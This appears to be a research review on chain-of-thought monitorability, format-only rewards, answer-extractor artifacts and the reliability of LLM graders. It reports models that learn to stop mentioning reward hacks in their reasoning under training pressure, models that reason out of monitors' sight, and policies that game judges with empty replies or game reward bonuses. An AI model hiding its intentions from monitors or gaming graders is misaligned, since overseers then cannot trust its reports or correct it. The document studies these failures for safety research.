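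People who hold this view don't ask for a ban on training a model's reasoning traces. If feedback on the traces made the model behave much better and made the traces only slightly less informative, they think a developer could reasonably accept the loss. They make no recommendation about showing traces to users. Users who saw the traces could report problems, but the developer might then feel pressure to make the traces look safe.

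DeepSeek deliberately made R1's reasoning traces more readable. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the earlier model R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and switched between languages. The developers first trained R1 on a large collection of worked reasoning, including R1-Zero traces that people had corrected. They then added a reward for not mixing languages.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Scores with the reward were about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable output.

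This was a small sacrifice for readability, but the test doesn't show whether the traces became more or less revealing. A language reward is probably less risky than a penalty for suspicious reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning in English can state its bad intentions in English without losing any of that reward.

Other companies try not to score traces at all. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. But Redwood Research reports that a technical error later exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The group estimates that setting up a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. As one check, it suggests changing only the trace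 in a sample of episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models. Its investigation found no clear damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Traces seemed to have little effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

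The reviewer also explains what this evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. Suppose the model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, but the training is so large that this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The monitorability score might not change, because it measures more common things. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

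### When developers leave traces alone

Traces may become harder to read even if no one scores them. R1-Zero's traces, for example, mixed languages before DeepSeek added the language reward. Korbak and colleagues expect the risk to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Earlier methods kept models close to ordinary language because they relied mostly on text that people had written or judged. A reward for right answers doesn't specifically encourage ordinary language.

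*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar result for small models trained on programming, mathematics and Lean tasks. In mathematics and Lean, traces became less informative even when the models were rewarded only for the task, and monitors became much less accurate. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse in all three settings, but leaving it out was not enough to keep traces informative in mathematics and Lean.

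Better models may also need to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what models can do without a trace and how well they can control the traces they write. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without a trace, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds that models do more unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text.

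This may already be happening. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak. According to a news report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, a design that can pass text through the same layers more than once. If the 60-layer model could go through its layers four times before writing anything, it could finish the 200-step calculation without writing down any of the steps.

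The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view of the general trend. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

If traces get worse by themselves, developers may have to train them to be useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for traces that are informative about what the model goes on to do. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a task X, a trace T and an output Y, the standard definition is

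$$I(T;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,T)$$

H is the reader's uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a reader who knows only the task thinks the model is equally likely to cheat or be honest, and wants to know only which it did. H is then one bit. A trace that settles the question carries one bit of information, and a trace that looks the same in both cases carries none.

Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried this on three kinds of model whose traces had become less useful, including models that had learned to satisfy a monitor. It improved monitorability in every case. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict in models whose traces were already useful.

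These results are a good reason not to treat all training of traces as harmful. A penalty for suspicious words rewards a model for leaving them out, whereas this method rewards it for revealing what it will do. The method can still fail, because a real output has many details besides whether the model cheated, and a trace could reveal much about the harmless ones while omitting the one an overseer most needs to know.

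### Comparing traces with and without pressure

A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same length of time, with the same reward for results. One copy would also get a reward for good-looking traces. Researchers would then compare traces from cases where the two copies behaved the same way, judged by their actions alone. Without this matching, one copy could mention cheating less often just because it cheated less. Training time must be equal because traces can get worse under the task reward alone.

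The researchers could measure readability with the method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which a language model scores each trace for legibility and for coverage, meaning how fully the trace sets out the reasoning behind the answer. They would also need to know how well a reader could use the trace to tell cheating from honest work.

If the rewarded traces were more readable but made cheating harder to spot, developers should stop rewarding how traces look. If cheating became easier to spot, that would support the view that a required form helps the checker. People who think good form is easy to imitate would expect a clean trace to reveal little in either copy. People who trust only machine-checked form would want a program to check the model's actions regardless of the traces.

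Google has made a roughly similar comparison. Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward could take the traces into account. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61% in relative terms. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the traces were hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

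If honest traces never mention hacking, the absence of any mention multiplied the odds that the work was honest by about 9 at the start of the first run, but by less than 3 at the end. The second run suggests that pressure on the traces caused this drop. But hacking also became more common during the first run, and the later hacks may have been of a different kind, perhaps one that needs less reasoning. A stricter test would compare the same kinds of hack in both runs.

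## Whether learning the answer format means giving better answers

Models rewarded for how their answers look score much higher in mathematics, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. This effect is stranger than that of rewarding how their reasoning looks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used a format-only reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba. Their prompts asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The model earned 1 point if a program could find a final answer in its output, right or wrong, and 0 if not. After training on 1,209 problems, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the score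 to 73.6%, so the format reward produced 77% as much improvement.

Rulin Shao and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). In their experiment, as Lyu reports in *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), rewarding the 7-billion-parameter version of the model just for producing a box raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from the true reward.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same 7B model, rewarding one for format and the other for correct answers. For about the first 15 training steps, the two copies improved at a similar rate, and the researchers attribute about 85% of this early improvement to format. After that, the copy rewarded for format barely improved through step 100.

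They repeated the comparison on other models. These are average scores on three sets of competition problems:

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
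| OctoThinker 8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

One of the three sets, the 2024 AIME (an American school competition), has only 30 questions, so one question changes the three-set average by more than a point. The gap between 91% and 101% is not meaningful, but the lower figures for OctoThinker and Mathstral suggest that the effect depends a good deal on the model.

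How much a format reward improves scores also depends on the problems. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the format reward produced 77% of the true reward's gain on MATH-500 but only 15% on the much harder 2024 AIME, where it raised the score from 6.7% to 8.3%, while the true reward raised it to 17.1%.

### Why a reward for format raises the score

Xin and colleagues think the model already had enough mathematical knowledge but used it badly. Qwen2.5-Math can solve many problems at least once in 64 attempts, but it does much worse with only one. On this account, reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more common and teaches the model little that is new.

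A result from Wang and colleagues supports this. When they put one worked problem in the 7B model's prompt, without any training, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on that problem with the true reward took it to 79.2%. A model can't learn much mathematics from a single example, so it must have already had most of the ability.

The bad habit seems to have been failing to finish. Around 40% of the 1.5B model's outputs on MATH-500 ended in repetition, and only 60% contained a boxed answer. The repetition rate was about 2% for a Llama model that Wang and colleagues also tested. Rewarding a model for giving a readable answer favors outputs that stop repeating and commit to one.

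The untrained model seems to have written few correct answers outside the box, where the scoring program would have missed them. Wang and colleagues used another language model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each output contained the correct answer anywhere. It put the untrained model's accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the program's 36.0%. They didn't use this judge on the model trained for format, but that training started from the same untrained model. If the program missed few correct answers before training, the later rise to 65.0% must mostly mean that the model was giving more correct answers.

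Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and researchers have raised concerns that Qwen2.5's training data included test problems. If so, a format reward could be drawing out remembered answers. Xin and colleagues responded by testing on the 2025 AIME and other problems the model was unlikely to have seen, and still found considerable gains.

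The method tested there also rewarded length, giving the most points to responses half as long as the maximum. On the original tests, the 7B model scored 56.8 with this combined reward, which never checks an answer, and 53.0 with the true reward. More than half of that difference came from two AIME questions.

Wang and colleagues provide a small check on whether memorisation explains the gains from a reward based on format alone. Their model's score rose by 1.6 points on the 2024 AIME, which it could have seen in training, and by 0.8 points on the 2025 AIME, which it could not. The exams have so few questions that these gains are practically the same, so memory may matter less than difficulty. But the format reward did so little on either exam that the comparison is weak evidence about MATH-500, where the gain was large.

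### When only the place of the answer changes

Learning the answer format seems to have led models to give more correct answers in mathematics, but in other subjects it can raise a model's score without changing its answers.

Developers often train a model on mathematics and then test it on general knowledge or science to see whether it has learned something that carries over. The answer extractor searches for the model's choice in a particular place, often a box. Mathematical training teaches the model to put its answers in the box, so the extractor can find more of them afterwards, on any subject.

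Lyu measured how much of the reported improvement comes from learning the answer format. One question in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a girl's average speed. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR on mathematics, it ended with "Anna's average speed is" followed by a boxed B. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that looks only in boxes counts only the second.

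Lyu collected extractors from public code and also wrote one that treats the two styles alike. It accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or on a line by itself. If it finds no answer, it counts the reply as wrong. Call the public extractor h and this fixed extractor ω. The same stored outputs then give two measures of improvement:

$$g_{\text{rep}}=\text{acc}(\text{RL},h)-\text{acc}(\text{base},h)$$

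$$g_{\text{fix}}=\text{acc}(\text{RL},\omega)-\text{acc}(\text{base},\omega)$$

Here acc is accuracy, "base" is the model before reinforcement learning and "RL" the model after it. The reported gain is g_rep, and the fixed-extractor gain is g_fix. The difference between them is the format gain, and dividing it by the reported gain gives the format share:

$$D=g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{D}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

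On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points under the box-only extractor and by 9.8 points under the fixed extractor, using the same outputs. The format gain was therefore 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share was 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

Even the 9.8-point gain probably overstates how much training improved the answers. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the untrained model's 500 replies, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Another extractor found the right answer in 43 of those 56, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting those 43 raises the untrained model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%. Independent readers checked the replies to 80 of the questions and found each model right 90.0% of the time. Training may have hardly improved the answers on this test.

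The size of the improvement depended almost entirely on where the extractor looked:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain on the same ARC-Challenge outputs |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box | +30.6 |
| In the box or after a phrase that states the answer (Lyu's own) | +9.8 |
| In the box first, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The last extractor measured a loss because the trained model had started putting its answers in boxes, which that extractor does not detect. In 14 of the 25 comparisons that Lyu could check on tests outside mathematics, the same extractor gave the trained model a score of exactly zero.

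Lyu then combined 46 comparisons, each involving one pair of models, one test, one prompt and one extractor. They covered four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Lyu added up the gains before dividing, to keep tiny gains from dominating the average. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain.

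The fixed extractor might have favoured one of the models, so Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the replies, with a third to settle disagreements. These readers were given the question and one reply, but not the correct answer or which model had written the reply. Their readings put the format share of the gain at 77%, with an uncertainty range of about 70% to 85%. By a rule Lyu had set beforehand, the test of whether the readers agreed with the extractor was inconclusive, but even at the low end of that range, most of the gain was format gain.

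Training could do little to improve the answer format in mathematics. At least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor found on MATH-500 and GSM8K were in a box, both before and after training. Wang and colleagues similarly found that their untrained model rarely put a finished answer in the wrong place, though it often didn't finish.

### How far the 82% applies

The prompt can greatly change the format share. In an early trial by Lyu with a different instruction to use the box, the share for one pair of models on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% in the main experiment. The untrained model gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies, and the trained model in 24%. When they gave readable answers, their accuracy was similar, at 55.8% for the untrained model and 56.7% for the trained one.

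The trained model improved mainly by answering more questions. Lyu's method doesn't count this as format gain, and a non-answer like "I don't know" is worse for a user than an answer that is right more than half the time. But the higher score is not a sign of better reasoning.

Scale may matter even more. Lyu also tested a 32B model trained with a different method, DAPO, and found a format share of only 2.1%, with an uncertainty range of −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had decided before the test to limit the main result to models of 7B and below if the share was under 40%. The untrained 32B model already used the box in 99% of its replies when asked to, and even after training it rarely used the box unasked. Because this is a single pair of models, the size, the training method or the starting model could explain the difference.

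The 82% is not an estimate of how exaggerated developers' published results are, because Lyu chose the prompts and which extractors to apply to which tests. Several of the public extractors came from mathematics code whose authors don't use them on ARC-Challenge or MMLU. Nearly all of the reported gain also came from extractors that look in the box first, and the one that then searches the text had a format share of 56%. Three pairs of Qwen models accounted for 98.5% of the gain.

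Their results could include some gain from learning the answer format, though. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training subject. For at least 13 of those sets, the developers had extracted the answers from generated text.

A poor extractor can also make a model look worse than it is. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics test in which the trained model ran out of space for its reasoning before it reached the boxed answer. The extractor then took a number from the middle of the working, which made the model appear broken. With more space and an extractor that did not guess, the model scored 90.5%. The untrained model scored 89.5% on the same test, and with only 200 questions that difference could easily be chance.

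### Adding format points or multiplying by them

A model gets credit for a right answer only if the grader can read its format, so developers have good reason to teach a readable one. They can add points for format to points for correctness, or they can give no points unless the format is right. Let F be 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

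| Output | Sum, F + C | Product, F × C |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 |

If a reward adds a format score to a correctness score, a well-formatted wrong answer can score as high as a badly formatted right one, whereas multiplying the two gives the wrong answer zero. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for proofs uses its format score as a multiplier. A strict answer extractor has a similar effect even without explicit multiplication, because a right answer it can't find gets no credit.

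The sum does have an advantage early in training. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage, A, is positive. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but four have the right format. If the reward is the sum of the format and correctness scores, those four get A = 1 and the others get A = −1, so the model learns the format. If the reward is the product of the scores, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. Verma describes a run where the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps.

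Once the model always uses the format, adding the format and correctness rewards has the same effect as multiplying them. Suppose all eight attempts have the right format and two are correct. The sum gives the correct attempts 2 and the others 1, while the product gives them 1 and 0. Subtracting the average reward leaves the same values in both cases, so each attempt has the same A under the sum as under the product.

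A format reward can discourage the better way to solve a problem if that way makes a format error more likely. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model could request particular frames before answering, but each request had to follow a set format. At first, the format reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The model soon made far fewer requests, because it could earn the format reward without risking a format error in a request by answering immediately, even with a guess.

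Suppose, for example, that a guess always has the right format and is correct 25% of the time. If the model looks at the video first, it makes a format error 30% of the time and gets no reward. When it gets the format right, its answer is correct 60% of the time.

| | Guess | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with a sum | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.7 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.12 |
| Average reward with a product | 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

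Guessing earns the higher total, although looking first gives more right answers. A smaller format bonus would fix this example. With 0.1 points for format instead of 1, guessing earns 0.35 and looking first earns 0.49. The two earn the same when the bonus is about 0.57, but a developer wouldn't normally know the error rates needed to calculate that figure, and those rates change as the model learns.

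He and colleagues dropped the format reward. Before reinforcement learning began, they had taught the model the format with 2,392 worked examples. A badly written request ended the attempt, so the model could not earn the accuracy reward. This avoids the early problem with multiplying the format and accuracy rewards, since the model can already produce the format when the rewards begin.

Verma warns that a model may earn the easy format points and stop there, with perfect format and zero accuracy, but gives no measurements of this. The measured example is an agent that searched for information to answer questions. Its reward combined a score for the answer with a bonus for using what it had found and penalties for wasteful, repeated or badly formatted searches. At one point the training score was about 0.50 and looked healthy, but the share of test questions the agent answered exactly right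 had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The bonus and most of the penalties concern the agent's behaviour more than its format, but, as with format points, the agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly.

Verma's solution was to let the extras count only as far as the answer was right:

$$R=f+f\,\sigma(f)\times E$$

Here f is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, E is the total of the extras for good behaviour, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as f goes from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer gets none of the extras, a half-right one gets 31% of them, and a perfect one gets 73%. Verma reports that this stopped the agent from exploiting the reward.

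Giving a model extra reward for requests only when its final answer is correct can still reward bad steps that happen to precede a right answer. After He and colleagues introduced this condition, the model's reasoning sometimes selected one part of a video, but the model then requested another. They added a program that gave such attempts a score of zero.

### What a learned format tells the reader

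Wang and colleagues report how many MATH-500 outputs contained a box and how many were right, but not how many right answers had a box. Assuming that every right answer had one gives the highest likelihood ratios for a box that these figures allow.

| | Outputs with a box | Right answers | Wrong outputs with a box | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 36.0% | 38% | 2.7 |
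| Format reward | 94% | 65.0% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Correctness reward | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 1.0 |

Before training, a box could have been a fairly useful sign of correctness, because it showed that the model had at least reached an answer. After training with the true reward, the model was right about twice as often, but every wrong answer had a box too, so the box couldn't be used to tell which answers were right.

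A missing box is still a warning sign, but after training with the format reward, checking for it would have flagged at most 6% of the outputs, while 35% were wrong.

These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, most of them small. Today's leading models usually follow a requested format even before this kind of mathematical training. If they also finish their answers, a format reward should help them little, and the format gain should be close to the 2% that Lyu found at 32B, though this is a guess based on one pair of models.

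To test whether learning the answer format improves the answers, a developer could take a current large model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning and train two copies, rewarding one only for format and the other for correct answers. The test questions should be newer than the training data, so that the model can't have memorised them, and should include subjects other than mathematics. The same outputs would then be scored by a strict answer extractor, a lenient one, and readers who don't know which copy wrote them. Unfinished replies would be counted separately.

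If the readers found that the copy trained on format had improved on new questions it had previously failed to finish, format training would still be helping the model use knowledge it already had. If scores improved only under the strict extractor, the model would have learned only where to write its answer. Most of this test needs no new training, because developers already have outputs from before and after reinforcement learning and could score them again with a second extractor. But they seldom release early versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't do the same.

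## Whether graders can tell a well-presented answer from a correct one

An answer extractor can mark a right answer wrong because of where or how the model wrote it. An LLM judge avoids many of these errors because it reads the whole reply and can recognise that "one half" and 0.5 are the same number. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 94% of a public set of answers, compared with 67% for a program with fixed rules. But because an LLM judge reads the prose, it may give credit for the writing as well as the answer.

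### Judges with an answer key

Grading is easy for a judge with an answer key. It receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and outputs YES if the reply agrees with the correct answer and NO if it doesn't. When developers use such a judge for RLVR, the model gets a reward of 1 for each YES and 0 for each NO.

Zhao and colleagues discovered a weakness in these judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only the openings of solutions, such as a heading or a promise to work through the problem, in fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these replies correct.

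The researchers then tested a range of judges on questions from five test sets, using ten replies that contained no answer, so the right verdict was always NO. Some replies were stock openings, and others were only a punctuation mark or a space.

| Judge | Empty replies passed, average | Highest rate for one reply on one test set | Agreement with people on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
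| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qwen2.5-72B passed two-thirds of the replies that had no answer in them, even though its kappa with people on ordinary replies was 0.88. A developer who had tested it only on ordinary replies would have had good reason to trust it.

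These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But even a low error rate can be a problem in training if the questions are hard. If a judge grades every real attempt correctly, a model that solves 30% of its problems gets an average reward of 0.30 for attempting them. An empty reply gets about 0.67 from Qwen2.5-72B and 0.15 from GPT-4o, so of these two judges, only Qwen rewards empty replies more than attempts. If the model solves just 5% of the problems, every judge in the table gives empty replies a higher average reward than attempts. Models often begin their solutions with phrases like these, so training only has to teach them to stop there.

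### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 replies that other researchers had collected and labelled as right or wrong. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually describes what must be found but doesn't give the answer. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, checked that the combined set contained none of the ten test replies, and trained new judges on it.

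The smaller new judge, with 7 billion weights, passed 0.1% of the empty replies on average. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it hadn't simply learned to output NO more often.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. The same 7B model passed 12.6% of the empty replies before any of this training and 1.1% after other researchers trained it on the original 160,000 examples. The extra 20,000 mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case is more important to a developer because training rewards a model for finding whichever reply works best.

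Some common ways to improve a judge were unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B passed fewer empty replies (51%, down from 67%), but Qwen2.5-7B passed far more (40%, up from 13%). Larger Qwen judges weren't always safer either. The models with 7 and 14 billion weights best balanced accuracy and resistance to empty replies, and those with 32 and 72 billion were easier to fool.

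Hiding the question from the judge worked much better in mathematics. Given only the reply and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B passed none of the empty replies on GSM8K, down from 88%, and 3% on MATH, down from 79%. A judge that is given the question may start solving it, get the answer in the key, and output YES largely regardless of the reply. This would also help explain why larger models can do worse. On the two sets of more general questions, hiding the question cut the rate from 51% to 5% on one set but only from 62% to 50% on the other. Outside mathematics, a judge also often needs the question to interpret the reply.

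### Graders of written proofs

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so the grader has to follow the argument. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs by three AI models of 145 competition problems. Human experts marked them from 0 to 7. The researchers then asked language models to mark the same proofs with different amounts of help. The results for OpenAI's o3 were:

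| What o3 had besides the problem and the proof | Average error, in points | Average score minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| A correct solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped graders more than the correct solution did. A scheme lists the steps that earn points and the claims that earn none, so a grader using one has to look for particular steps in the proof. A grader with only a correct solution has to decide which differences between the proof and the solution matter. Providing a solution reduced DeepSeek R1's average error only from 2.84 to 2.74, whereas a scheme reduced it to 1.30.

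Without either aid, o3 over-scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with both aids, so it was worse at telling good proofs from bad ones as well as too generous overall. It over-scored by 1.4 points on problems it couldn't solve itself, which are where a developer most needs a reliable grader.

Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without help differed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. One proof of a Putnam problem relied on an inequality that is false for some of the numbers it covers. Without help, o3 gave this proof 7 points and described it as essentially correct, but with help it identified the error and gave 1 point.

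The 80% is some evidence that presentation misled the grader, but it isn't proof. Nearly all proofs by these models look sophisticated, so most of the 20 would probably look that way even if o3 had ignored presentation. A fairer comparison would also count the sophisticated-looking proofs among those o3 graded correctly, or present the same error plainly and see whether the score fell.

The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, used o3 with both aids and combined five independent scores. To test it, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had different graders choose the best one for each problem. The choices of a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48 points from the experts. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

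ProofGrader over-scored 10.8% of the proofs in the main set by more than one point, and under-scored 12.2% by more than one point. Some of the over-scored proofs had a section for every item in the marking scheme, even though their central claim was false. A marking scheme can therefore become another form for a model to imitate. This would matter more in training, where a model could learn what the schemes usually require, but Ma and colleagues had not yet used ProofGrader to train a model.

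o3's agreement with the experts also depended partly on using the same schemes. When the researchers gave it a newly generated scheme for each problem, its average error rose from 0.96 to about 1.2 points. A developer with no expert marks to match should probably expect an error closer to 1.2.

### Planted errors in correct proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors that should lower the mark by a chosen number of points, such as a lemma used without justification. The resulting 48 solutions mostly followed a correct proof, which kept their presentation fairly constant, but they deserved different marks.

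They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is how often one marker gives i points and the other gives j, and E_ij is how often that would happen if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The statistic is 1 when the markers agree perfectly and about 0 when their marks are unrelated.

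Two human experts reached 0.76. Every AI model stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. In a closer comparison of four models with both aids, three were too generous: Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4 points on average, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by 0.6. The test covered only six problems, and stronger models than these four now exist. But unfamiliar writing or strange methods are unlikely to explain the result, because most of each proof was close to the solution the grader was given.

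Ospanov and colleagues had a grading model write a defence of every possible score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair those defences were, focusing on scores that looked promising or that it had rarely tried. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.46 with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions, and rose to 0.63 with the new method. Its overscoring fell from 1.3 points to 0.3. DeepSeek's agreement didn't improve.

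They also used Claude Opus 4.6 to plant errors in many more proofs, and trained two smaller models to mark them. The 9-billion-parameter model's agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it was given a correct solution and a marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. It seems to have learned to use the solution and scheme better, but not to find errors without them. The test proofs were also synthetic, so the gain on other proofs may be smaller.

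### Real students' answers

If presentation were the whole problem, answers should be easier to mark when they are all in the same style. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* with 224 expert-marked answers from real high-school exams, covering 14 problems. A second person re-marked 50 of the answers, giving exactly the same score to 82% of them and never differing from the original score by two points or more.

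AI judges did much worse, although they had a correct solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro gave the experts' exact score to 38% of the answers and was off by at least two points on 29%. GPT-5.2 was off by at least two points on 41%. In the serious mistakes the researchers analysed, Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, or overlooked a missing condition that the experts considered important.

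The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had misjudged by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard style with the same reasoning. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 (88.9%) and scored only two exactly right. The eight that improved are weak evidence that style mattered, because a judge's scores vary from one attempt to the next. A few of its worst mistakes would probably have shrunk if it had marked the original answers again.

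This result doesn't contradict what Ma and colleagues found about polished proofs, because Mao and colleagues tested whether untidy writing prevents a judge from marking fairly, not whether tidy writing makes a judge too generous. Testing that would require making well-written wrong answers untidy. Their experiment does show that an easy fix, putting every answer into the same style before marking, will leave most of the serious mistakes in place.

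The same judges graded AI models' answers to the same problems more accurately. Gemini was off by at least two points on only 13% of them. Mao and colleagues think this is because students make a wider variety of mistakes. When they measured how well another language model could predict each error, the students' errors were much less predictable than the models', and rewriting them in a standard style didn't help. Part of the gap could also come from the software that transcribed the students' handwriting and translated it into English, though the researchers checked the results and removed unusable answers. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a judge only on AI-written answers may overestimate its accuracy.

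### What process reward models notice

A process reward model (PRM) judges each step, so a good overall layout should have less effect on its scores. That expectation was part of the case for process supervision, and *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested it by altering solutions and recording how the scores changed. A good PRM should give about the same score when only the wording changes, and a much lower one when the reasoning no longer works.

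| Change to the solution or question | Average change in Skywork's score | Average change in Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Wordier solution | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
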